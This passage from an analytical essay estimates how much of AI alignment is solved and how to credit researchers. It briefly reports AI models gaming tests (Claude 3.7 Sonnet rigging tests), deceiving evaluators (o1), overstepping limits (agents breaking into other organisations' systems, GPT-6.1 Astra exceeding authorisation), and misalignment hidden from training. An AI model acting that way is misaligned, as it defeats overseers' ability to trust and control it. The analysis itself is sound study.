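Leike is more hopeful but divides the problem in much the same way. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, in which he immediately adds that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He had been unsure whether developers could keep language models aligned while training them more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. The first models to receive a lot of this training gave cause for concern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigged software tests so that its code would pass, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived its evaluators.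 Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working in "easy mode", because models aren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to break once models far exceed human ability.

The share these views imply depends on how big the hard part is. Suppose researchers have finished half of the easy part and none of the hard part. They have solved 10% of the problem if the hard part makes up 80% of the work, but 2.5% if it makes up 95%. Two people who agree on everything known about today's models could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of four.

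The share can also fall while models improve. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's failure rate falls from 1 task in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, but it takes on tasks where each failure does four times the damage. The expected damage per task doubles. An essay from OpenAI calls for extreme caution and predicts capability jumps in the next few years at least as large as the recent ones, so the stakes may well keep rising.

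The improvement itself may also overstate progress, because developers look for misbehaviour and train against whatever they find. This would improve observed behaviour even if it left hidden misalignment unchanged.

### Whether present work will carry over

Some researchers would put the share solved close to zero. According to Dearnaley, two beliefs make this conclusion easier to reach. The first is that most current work won't help people control a superintelligence, and may even mislead them. The second is that success requires an abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on or nobody has thought of yet. If both are true, most of the 10,000 person-years were at best a broad preliminary exploration.

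Yudkowsky makes a version of this argument. He thinks a textbook from the future might contain a simple method that works, but that the field can take decades to find simple ideas. His example is the small mathematical function inside each unit of a neural network, which researchers took many years to replace with a simpler and better one. On this view, a field accumulates complicated methods that work on present models before it finds the simple one, and those methods don't indicate how close the field is to finding it.

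Dearnaley's first reply is that safety in aviation or nuclear power came from adding many layers of precaution and fixing flaws one at a time. He considers cryptography, where a single discovery can matter enormously, the exception, and sees no strong reason to think alignment resembles it. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but those industries never had to protect people from a machine looking for gaps in the precautions.

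Dearnaley's second reply is that a method of control doesn't have to be cleverer than the mind it controls. Evolution motivates people through simple brain chemicals such as oxytocin, which helps bond parents to their children. He understands how this works and could perhaps have resisted it, but he preferred to marry and raise a child. He takes this as evidence that simple motives can keep working in a mind that fully understands them.

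Dearnaley's example also gives reason to worry, because he says he is loyal to the rewards evolution gave him but only weakly loyal to their purpose, which was leaving as many descendants as possible. A superintelligence that treated human welfare the same way might follow the letter of its training and ignore the purpose. Dearnaley agrees that people have to do better than evolution did and that his own experience is far from a test.

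Another argument for optimism is that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, so people only need to align the next one, with help from the models they already trust. If so, the relevant share is progress on that single step, which could be quite high. But every step has to succeed. If each has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60% (these numbers are also invented).

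Hubinger supports using AI systems as alignment researchers but wouldn't leave the hard problems to them. People would first have to align these systems, which may require solving some of those problems. If companies are racing each other, there may also be too little time to do the work at the end.

These disagreements mean that the same percentage can reflect very different beliefs. Suppose Ana is confident that the field has solved 10% of the problem. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that present work carries over, in which case the field has solved 20%, and a 50% chance that it is worthless. Ben's expected share is also 10%, so with a fixed necessity factor they give past research the same credit. But Ana expects the rest to take 90,000 more person-years, while Ben thinks that either 40,000 more will be enough or no amount of the present kind of work will be. He would therefore want some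 people looking for a different approach.

### The incidents of 2026

All of these assessments predate the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

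The break-ins count most heavily against estimates that relied on developers' own tests. Anthropic's audits had missed the severity of the problem, so anyone who had counted clean audits as progress has to lower their estimate somewhat. The break-ins also weaken the case for Hubinger's confidence that developers can deal with easily detected misbehaviour. Breaking into another company's computers is fairly easy to detect, at least afterwards, so even the easier part of the problem was further from solved than it had seemed.

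The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more ambiguous. Tests caught the problem before the public got the model, and the company acted on the result at some disadvantage to itself. Both are good signs if solving alignment includes persuading developers to hold back unsafe systems. But the tests didn't fix the problem, and OpenAI had not managed to train a new flagship model to stay within its limits.

Neither event provides much evidence about the hardest part. The near-zero view never depended on present models behaving well, so someone who holds it has little reason to revise it. Someone who shared Dearnaley's 10% estimate might reasonably lower it, but the events don't show by how much.

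### How such percentages have done elsewhere

People have also made percentage estimates for large projects that have since finished, including rocketry, one of Dearnaley's examples. By 1954, 77% of the time between 1903 and the Moon landing had passed, but engineers had put in only about 27,000 person-years, less than 1% of the eventual total. Dearnaley says most informed observers at that point would have expected a Moon landing to be decades or even generations away. It took 15 years because the United States government increased the effort enormously.

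The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with a 15-year schedule for reading the full sequence of human DNA, followed a similar course. In the autumn of 1998, more than halfway through that schedule, laboratories had finished only about 6% of the sequence. At that rate, the work would have taken more than a century. Faster machines and more money allowed the project's leaders to announce completion in 2003.

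The Human Genome Project was close to an ideal case for a percentage, since researchers knew roughly how many letters of DNA there were to read. Even so, the finished sequence of 2003 left out about 8% of the genome because those parts were too repetitive for the methods of the time. Researchers published the missing parts in 2022.

A closer precedent comes from AI. Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked a small number of experienced AI researchers how far their subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Most said between 5% and 10% of the way. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Around the same time, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers directly for dates, and the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts, a group that studies such forecasts,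 noted that the answers Hanson collected fit poorly with direct predictions.

Hanson's survey was informal, and the two surveys asked different people, so the comparison is loose. But a gap of centuries is too large for sampling to explain. Progress since Hanson's survey has been much faster than a linear extrapolation from its percentages would predict. The researchers may have estimated past progress fairly well, and the error may be in assuming that the next 20 years would bring progress at the same rate.

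Software projects tend to err in the other direction, by overstating progress. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, remarked in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that programmers describe their code as 90% finished for half of the time they spend writing it. Tarek Abdel-Hamid studied this pattern with a computer simulation in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (1988). Reported progress follows the plan until the project seems nearly done, and then hardly moves. He traced this to managers who underestimate the job at the start and judge progress by how much of the budget they have spent while there is little finished work to inspect. If a team plans for 100 person-years and the job needs 150, it will report 90% after 90 person-years, when it has done 60%.

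Estimates for alignment are open to both kinds of error, which affect different parts of the calculation. If the field grows quickly, or AI systems take over much of the research, the remaining 90% could take far less time than the first 10% did. That would affect whether a solution arrives before superintelligence, but it wouldn't change the credit for each past person-year. If undiscovered work makes the problem twice as large as Dearnaley supposed, however, the field has solved 5% of it, and each past person-year receives half as much credit.

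## How much work the field has done

The 10% estimate covers everything researchers have achieved since the field began, so dividing the credit among them requires the total effort over the same period. The field's current headcount is easier to find, but it is a poor substitute. If the field had always had 600 people, 25 years of work would come to 15,000 person-years. If it had grown by 21% a year to reach 600 over those 25 years, the total would be only about 3,400, and half of that work would be less than four years old.

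### People at safety organisations

The 600 and the 21% come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), in which Stephen McAleese listed 70 organisations doing technical AI safety research and estimated how many full-time-equivalent staff each had working on it. The 67 still active had 604 in total. He counted another 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gave figures of about 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work.

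McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool, looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each one. At the big AI companies he counted only teams that work full-time on safety, which gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The count leaves out anyone who splits their time between safety and other AI research.

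Commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical safety staff, not 10. The researcher also noted that the list omitted several Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. On the non-technical side, McAleese had counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

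Turning these staff numbers into a cumulative total requires an assumption about each organisation's past size. McAleese's 2025 growth model assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since its founding. This gives about 3,500 person-years for his technical table by the end of 2025, close to the figure from steady growth. But 480 of those are for Google DeepMind, which is counted as having had 30 people working on safety every year since 2010. One reader who had been around in 2015 thought the model's figure of about 50 people for that year was too high and would have guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed. His 2022 analysis assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing to its present size, which would cut the total roughly in half.

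Another reader noticed that the new analysis showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the old one showed fewer than 50. The reader suspected that McAleese kept finding people who had already been working for years, so the true number today might be 50–100% higher than his count. That may be right, but the change in method also raised the figures for early years, so the increase is weaker evidence of missed researchers than it seems.

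### A wider definition

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley uses a broader total. He includes anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety or alignment, whether at a university, company, government institute or safety organisation, or on their own. Each counts as a fraction of a person according to the time they spend. He starts in 2001, when Yudkowsky published an early treatment of the subject. He had no direct count on this definition, so he asked chatbots to estimate one, with McAleese's figures as their main starting point.

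| Estimate | Person-years |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mainly from McAleese's data | 3,500–7,900 |
| Claude, mainly from McAleese's data | 3,800–12,600 |
| Claude, with wider research, first attempt | 4,500–12,000 |
| Claude, with wider research, second attempt | 5,300–8,700 |
| ChatGPT, with wider research, first attempt | 9,000–23,000 |
| ChatGPT, with wider research, second attempt | 12,000–26,000 |

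He also added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research into how neural networks learn, which he compares to the thermodynamics behind steam-engine safety. He then combined the lowest figures to get the bottom of his range, 3,600, and the highest figures to get the top, 27,000. The 10,000 in the middle is the geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of their product), so it is a little under three times the bottom and a little over a third of the top.

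Dearnaley could not find a clear reason why the chatbots disagreed. Most of the difference lies in how much they scaled up McAleese's numbers to allow for omissions and the wider definition. The six estimates range from 1 to more than 7 times the 3,500 person-years in McAleese's table. They are much weaker evidence than six independent counts would be, because they share a source and differ mainly in one guess. Asking the chatbots again could widen the range but not narrow it, because it runs from the lowest answer to the highest.

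A better check is to convert each total into the number of people working in the field today. With growth of 21% a year, 3,600 person-years implies about 600 full-time people, 10,000 implies 1,700, and 27,000 implies 4,700. The figure of 600 is roughly McAleese's count. Dearnaley's central estimate implies about 1,100 more full-time equivalents outside the teams on McAleese's list, and his high estimate implies about 4,100 more.

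### Safety papers

In one recent analysis, a language model classified papers accepted between 2019 and 2026 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Based on titles and abstracts, it labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025, then to 999 in 2026 with NeurIPS still to come. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

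The analysts also looked for links between the papers and a list of safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 with available full text did (16%). The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, which is far too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth has come from researchers whom such a list would leave out.

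This is good evidence for a multiplier above 1, though it doesn't show how far above. Safety organisations publish much of their work as reports and blog posts, so conference papers understate their share of the field. Someone who writes one safety paper may also spend the rest of the year on something else.

The papers are also unevenly spread over the problem. There are 657 on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and 457 on training methods for alignment. Only 34 are about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and nine are about AI control, which aims to keep people safe even if a model is misaligned. The analysts did not score papers by their relevance to existential risk.

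*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports a much larger count. ETO trained a model to find work broadly related to AI safety among research articles with English titles and abstracts. It found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The conference analysis found only 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023, mostly because it searched far fewer publications. Safety made up about 1% of the conference papers, so the shares differ much less than the counts.

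If the average article on ETO's list took a quarter of a person-year (a made-up figure), the list would represent 11,250 person-years by the end of 2023, more than Dearnaley's central estimate. Whether to count all of that effort depends on how much research on the safety of ordinary AI systems helps with aligning a superintelligence.

### Research in neighbouring fields

Gavin Leech tried to answer this in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He argued that academics in adjacent areas, most of whom would not describe their work as alignment research, contribute at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field. He began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated the share of their work that is relevant:

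relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

*C* is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *S* is the share that aims at short-term safety. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety. Robustness research is an example, because a system that fails on noisy input is less useful and less safe. *SL* is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps people control very advanced AI. Leech then cut the result by 80%, assuming that a year of adjacent work is worth a fifth of a year of work aimed directly at the problem.

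In an invented example with 90,000 academics, where *C* is 90%, *S* is 5%, and *CS* and *SL* are both 10%, the relevant share is 0.009 + 0.005, or 1.4%, which is 1,260 academics. The 80% cut reduces this to the equivalent of 252 dedicated researchers. Leech's narrower lists of people in the dedicated field at the time had only about 100 names each.

*SL* multiplies both terms, so halving it halves the answer. Leech accepted that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the relevant share could be near zero. In other respects he tried to keep his estimate low by leaving out industry and every academic field except computer science. He also didn't count academia's supply of experienced supervisors or its influence on policy.

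The main objection in the comments was that 80% is too small a cut. One commenter thought the core problems need focused attention from people trying to solve them, and estimated that the dedicated field does about 70% of all the valuable work. With the invented inputs above, the 1,260 academics together would then contribute only as much as 43 dedicated researchers, which implies a cut of about 97%. Another commenter thought that not knowing about the danger might make a researcher from 10% to 98% less useful.

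Leech listed nine relevant ideas from academia, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behavior. The first commenter replied that these came from two decades of work, while Leech had named two ideas from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more important. This is a fair point, but neither list is systematic, and Leech had only written down the academic examples he knew. After the discussion, he concluded, "Overall I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

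The calculation must count the same people in both the progress and the effort, though it needn't settle who contributed more. Dearnaley excludes researchers who help with safety only incidentally. If some of the 10% came from their work, leaving them out of the effort credits dedicated researchers with what other people did. If the excluded researchers have contributed the equivalent of another 10,000 dedicated person-years, the credit for each dedicated person-year falls from 2 microdooms to 1.

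### What the range does to the credit

The credit for a year's work differs greatly between the two ends of Dearnaley's range, with the share solved fixed at 10% and the necessity factor at the invented 0.2 used earlier.

| Person-years spent | Credit per person-year, as a share of a solution | Credit in microdooms | Person-years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 0.000028 | 5.6 | 32,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 2 | 90,000 |
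| 27,000 | 0.0000037 | 0.74 | 243,000 |

Each person-year gets 7.5 times as much credit in the top row as in the bottom row. The amount of work remaining differs by the same factor, because in every row the field still has to do nine times as much work as it has done so far. If effort keeps growing at 21% a year and each person-year achieves as much as before, the remaining work would take about 12 years in every row, because a larger past total also implies a larger workforce today.

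### Weighting for quality

A person-year from a new student counts the same in these totals as one from the field's most productive researcher. Some models of programmes that recruit and train safety researchers adjust for this with a unit called the quality-adjusted research year. This is 2,000 hours of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with malicious inputs). Other work is converted into this unit using weights for the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of the topic. As an invented example, if a PhD student counts as half a scientist, has twice the average ability and works on a topic three times as relevant, a year of the student's work equals 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 quality-adjusted years.

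A programme's value is the number of quality-adjusted years expected with it minus the number expected without it. In these models, a university student group costs $350,000 and adds 50 quality-adjusted years, or about 140 per million dollars. A workshop at the NeurIPS conference costs $110,000 and adds 360, or about 3,300 per million. The comparison depends on guesses about how many people each programme influences and what they go on to study.

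The models also treat research as 20% less valuable for each year it comes later, because early work can shape a growing field. One year of research today is therefore worth six years of research done eight years from now. The modellers used this discount to compare future programmes, but applying it to the past shows how much a quality weight can change the total. If the field grew by 21% a year to reach 600 people in 2025, it had about 90 people in 2015, and their work that year would count as about 830 person-years at 2025 values. The total since 2001 would be 23,000 person-years with the weighting and 3,400 without it.

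Someone could just as reasonably argue that research gets more useful over time, because researchers can study models closer to the ones they are worried about. If each year's work is worth 20% more than the year before, the total falls to about 1,900. The two assumptions about timing give totals that differ by a factor of 12 for the same people working the same hours, which is a wider gap than between the two ends of Dearnaley's range.

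Measuring research in quality-adjusted years makes disagreements about its value explicit but can't settle them, since every weight is someone's judgement of how much of one kind of research they would trade for another. Anyone who thinks present research won't carry over to superintelligence will set the relevance of most topics near zero. The models assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, which matters if a solution has to include getting developers to adopt it. They also don't estimate how much a quality-adjusted year lowers the risk.

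### Work done by AI systems

Hours of human work become a less reliable measure of effort once AI systems do some of the research. In the August 2026 experiments on ten kinds of bad behaviour, the agents worked for at most 2,400 hours in total, or 1.2 person-years if an agent hour counts as a human hour. But an agent may do far more or far less work in an hour than a person does.

An estimate can count only the people involved, or it can also count the time people would have needed to do the AI agents' work. If ten researchers spend a year supervising agents that do what would have taken ninety more people, the first method gives 10 person-years and the second gives 100, so the credit per person-year differs by a factor of ten. The first method is right for measuring what each of the ten people achieved. The second is better for estimating the size of the alignment problem, because handing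 work to machines doesn't make the problem look smaller.

People did nearly all of the past 10,000 person-years, so for now the choice mainly affects the 90,000 that remain. Dearnaley suggests that a data centre full of AI systems with near-genius ability, if people could trust them enough, might contribute millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years. People would still have to supply ideas and plan, supervise, check and replicate the work. He notes that safety research with human survival at stake involves an unusual amount of all this. If people had to do even 10% of the remaining work themselves, or 9,000 person-years, a field of 1,700 people would need more than five years, however many copies of a model were running.

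## Dividing credit for a joint solution

In the first worked example, an average person-year solved 0.00001 of the alignment problem. That average can be correct even if nobody's year of work solved exactly that much. But it is a mistake to treat it as a particular researcher's share of the solution, because discoveries depend on one another. If a method needs two ideas to work, and two people had one idea each, nothing in the method shows that each person contributed half of it.

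### Three ways to split the credit

In an invented example, a complete solution needs result A and either result B or result C. A might be a test that reveals when a model is hiding its intentions, and B and C might be two ways of training those intentions out of the model. Three teams each produce a different one of these results.

The simplest rule gives every team an equal share, which is a third of the solution.

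A team's counterfactual value is instead the share of the solution that would be lost without its result. Without A there is no solution, so A's team gets credit for all of it. Without B, A and C would still solve the problem, so B's team gets nothing. C's team also gets nothing, because A and B are enough.

A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined. For example, three results can arrive in six orders, and in each order one of them completes the solution.

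| Order of arrival | Result that completes the solution |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the solution in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. B and C each complete it in one order, so each has a value of 1/6.

With the invented necessity factor of 0.2, a full solution is worth 200,000 microdooms. From the same facts about the research, B's team can claim about 67,000 of them by equal share, none by counterfactual value, or about 33,000 by Shapley value. The equal share is an average, which is useful for judging afterwards whether the three projects together were worth their cost. The counterfactual value is what the world would have lost if one team had done nothing and the others had carried on. The Shapley value divides the whole credit according to what each result adds to the others,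 without favouring whoever came first or last.

### Parfit's trapped miners

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues against using equal shares to decide what to do, which he calls the share-of-the-total view. In his first case, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. You are one of five people who could help, but you could instead save ten other people elsewhere on your own. If all five go to the platform, your share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so on this view you should join. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so your joining saves no additional lives and the ten people elsewhere die.

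In the second case, only four people can help, and the lift needs all of them. This time you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so on the same view you should leave, and then all 100 miners die.

Parfit tries to repair the view by counting how your joining changes the other rescuers' shares. In the first case, joining cuts each of the other four rescuers' shares from 25 lives to 20. Subtracting those losses from your own share gives 20 − 20 = 0, which is correct. In the second case, joining raises each of the other three rescuers' shares from 0 to 25. Adding those gains to your own share gives 25 + 75 = 100, which is also correct. But now each of the four counts as saving all hundred miners, so the numbers are no longer shares. Parfit concludes that you should do whatever benefits people most in total.

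Research credit has the same problem. The earlier worked example credited an average person-year of alignment research with averting 2 microdooms. Going by that average, someone choosing between a year of research and another job that would avert 1 microdoom should choose the research. But if the field would reach the same results without her, her research averts nothing, and she gives up the 1 microdoom she could have averted in the other job. Dividing credit equally can also make research look less valuable than it is. Suppose a team needs a twentieth member to get a result worth 20 microdooms. Her equal share would be 1, so a job worth 5 looks better, but if she takes that job, the net loss is 15.

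The argument doesn't affect the field's total. If 10,000 person-years averted 20,000 microdooms, that remains true however anyone divides the credit. The average is the right figure for deciding whether the whole field should exist, because that choice is between all of the work and none of it, but it is the wrong figure for one researcher deciding whether to join.

Counterfactual value can mislead too. In Parfit's third case, five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough. None of the five makes a difference, since the other four would have saved the miners anyway, yet together they save a hundred lives. B and C are in the same position. Parfit answers that an act which benefits nobody by itself can still be right as part of a set of acts that together benefit people.

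### Whether Shapley values do better

Counterfactual values often don't add up to the value of the joint result, because they ignore sets of acts. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so both have a counterfactual value of zero, even though the invention was valuable. When two contributors are both essential, each gets credit for the whole result. In the A, B, C example, the values add up to one solution only by coincidence. If the third team had never found C, A and B would each have had a counterfactual value of 1.

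Double claims can lead to bad decisions. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each sees a choice between adding 15 units and adding 10. They both choose the joint project, which produces 15 units instead of the 20 they would get from the separate projects. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 7.5, so if they had compared that with 10, they would have funded the separate projects.

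Sempere also has a mathematical argument for the Shapley value, which is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The credits sum to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal credit, anyone who never adds anything gets no credit, and the credit for two steps together equals the sum of the credits for each step.

These are good reasons to prefer the Shapley value for dividing credit, but they don't make it a safe guide to action. Parfit's rescuers are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are the same as their equal shares, 20 and 25 lives. Anyone who compares those figures with the ten or 50 people they could save elsewhere makes both of the original mistakes. A commenter raised this objection to David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, which defends Shapley values. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that the calculation should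 include only people whose decisions are still open. If the other rescuers have already committed, you are the only contributor left to count. That gives the right answers, 0 and 100, but only because your Shapley value then equals your counterfactual value, the measure it was supposed to improve on.

Manheim thinks other people's decisions are usually still open, because large funders keep adjusting their plans in response to one another. He uses the example of three COVID-19 vaccine programmes, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each programme has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so its counterfactual value is 12.5% of the value of having a vaccine. The three counterfactual values add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one programme succeeds is 87.5%.

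The first commenter answered that 12.5% is correct only if the other two programmes are certain to go ahead. If they are also deciding, the figure has to reflect what they might do. The commenter then supposed that each programme costs a quarter of what a vaccine is worth. Running one or two programmes is then best, and either gives a net gain of 25% of a vaccine's value. If every team assumes the others will proceed and compares 12.5% with the cost, all three drop out. If every team instead compares its Shapley value, 29% before costs, with the cost, all three proceed and the net gain falls to 12.5%. Grilo pointed out that teams should compare their Shapley value with their other options as well as with doing nothing. Depending on those options, one team might then drop out.

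The commenter's solution was for the teams to talk to each other and agree on how many should proceed. This seems arithmetically right to me, because neither kind of credit shows how many programmes are worth running.

Parfit similarly advises people in cases like this to ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together, and to act together if they can persuade the others.

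Shapley values also depend on who counts as one contributor. If A's team splits its work into two papers and the solution needs both, A's combined credit rises from 2/3 to 5/6, while B and C fall from 1/6 to 1/12 each. In a similar example from Sempere, a charity that reminds people to get vaccinated gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but for only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies.

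The calculation also requires an estimate of what every possible combination of contributions would have achieved. Three contributions have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million. For alignment, nobody knows what most of those combinations would have achieved.

### Research that would have come later anyway

B's counterfactual value is zero because C already exists. More often, a rival team would have found the same result some years later, so the value of finding it first is the time gained.

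Suppose one team finds A in 2030, another team would otherwise have found it in 2033, and B is ready by 2030. The first team's work matters if superintelligence arrives during those three years. If the chance of that is 15%, the team has added 0.15 of a solution, or 30,000 microdooms with a necessity factor of 0.2. Splitting the credit equally between A and B would give the team half a solution, more than three times as much. But if neither B nor C is ready until 2035, the complete solution arrives in 2035 either way. Finding A early then makes no difference unless it helps someone find B or C sooner.

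Time saved on one part of a problem is therefore different from time saved on the whole. The difference is very large in a toy model from *A note about differential technological development*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking, takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 come in four 25-year pieces that can't be sped up by adding people.

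The five-year pieces make up 90% of the solution by effort, or 900 person-years. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and a research programme completes all of these pieces but also brings AGI forward by two years. The four long pieces need 25 years, so they cannot be finished in the 24 that remain, and there is no solution in time. If other people would have finished the short pieces within 26 years anyway, the programme gets credit for 0.9 of a solution by its share of the effort, but its counterfactual value is −1.

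A team that finishes one of the long pieces in 20 years doesn't speed up the whole solution either, unless the other three teams do the same. If all four do, each can claim the full five years saved, because any one of them could have erased the entire gain by finishing late.

Soares uses the model to argue against research that advances both alignment and AI capabilities, even if it helps alignment more. Several readers questioned whether real research divides up this way. One made the optimists' argument that people can align each new system with help from the previous one, so they might not need a complete theory first. Another noted that engineering often speeds up greatly when more people work on it, as it has in wartime. The response was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. A third reader asked whether building AGI also involves long pieces of work that can't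 be sped up. If it does, and safety researchers only speed up the other pieces, they may not bring AGI forward much.

Soares made up the figures to illustrate the argument, so they can't settle any of this. But the replies show that before calling a result a year of progress, someone would need to know which other parts of the solution were still missing and whether the result helped researchers find any of them sooner.

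### Asking researchers for the shares

Nobody can calculate these values for real alignment work, so the alternative is to ask people who know the research. Sempere (2022) did this in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* with six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They compared 15 works, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app that showed them two works at a time, and estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

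They largely agreed on the order but disagreed about how much the values differed. Fin Moorhouse rated the best work 5.1 orders of magnitude more valuable than the worst, a factor of about 126,000. Gavin Leech, who had earlier estimated academia's contribution to AI safety, put the gap at 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about four trillion. The average gap was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

If each person's 15 values are spaced so that every work is worth the same multiple of the one below it, Moorhouse's range gives the top work 57% of the total credit and the middle one 0.16%. Leech's range gives them 87% and 0.00004%. Both people would give one work most of the credit, but their shares for the middle work would differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

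Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged one work twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratios imply that the first work is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent, but one of his comparisons still came out as 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

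Some of this inconsistency comes from the design. The researchers spent only an hour or two on the task, and some were unsure what "value" meant. Sempere later decided that a repeat should specify counterfactual, Shapley or total value. For a result like B, that choice alone could change the answer from zero to a sixth of a solution. One participant, Linch Zhang, said he had little intuition for the counterfactual effect of research he hadn't thought about deeply, because most of the effect depends on whether particular chains of events happen. Very wide ranges can also be reasonable. In the comments, Leech defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki entry and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the grounds that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, a topic 1,000 times less important, and 1,000 times fewer new ideas.

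Sempere ran a second experiment with more time and discussion. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) had six researchers compare nine grants. Although Sempere had argued for Shapley values three years earlier, he asked for counterfactual values because estimating the Shapley value "is a headache". Participants first estimated a range for each grant by two methods, and in many cases the same person's two ranges for a grant didn't overlap.

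After an hour of discussion, the participants mostly agreed. Sempere treats this as only weak evidence of accuracy, since they may have shared useful knowledge or given in to social pressure. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach. One participant's range for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anyone's.

One participant went beyond comparisons and estimated that a year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, reduces existential risk by 0.03%. If that means percentage points, it is 300 microdooms, or 150 times the average in the worked example. Sixty-seven such years would account for all 20,000 microdooms credited to the field in that example, leaving nothing for the other 9,933 person-years. Both figures can be right, because counterfactual values don't have to add up to the total, but then the 300 microdooms can't be used as that year's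 share of the total.

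## The value of one more researcher

Someone deciding whether to become an alignment researcher wants to know her marginal value, which is how much the risk would fall if she joined everyone already working on it. This can be far lower than the average credit for past work, because existing researchers have taken the most promising projects.

The 2022 career estimate described earlier did not account for this when it divided the field's 10% chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. A commenter objected that a field of 500 probably has much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. Suppose 1,000 people would have a 10% chance and 500 would have 8%, a number made up for illustration. The 1,000 people would then average 100 microdooms each, but the second 500 would add an average of only 40. The estimate's author accepted the point and added a correction.

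### The 80,000 Hours formula

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, has long used a formula that starts from the present size of a field. It sets this out in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The formula has three terms, which *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, writes out in roughly this form:

**good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase ÷ extra person).**

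80,000 Hours calls these terms scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability was a qualitative score until *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. That share might be 10–100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow.

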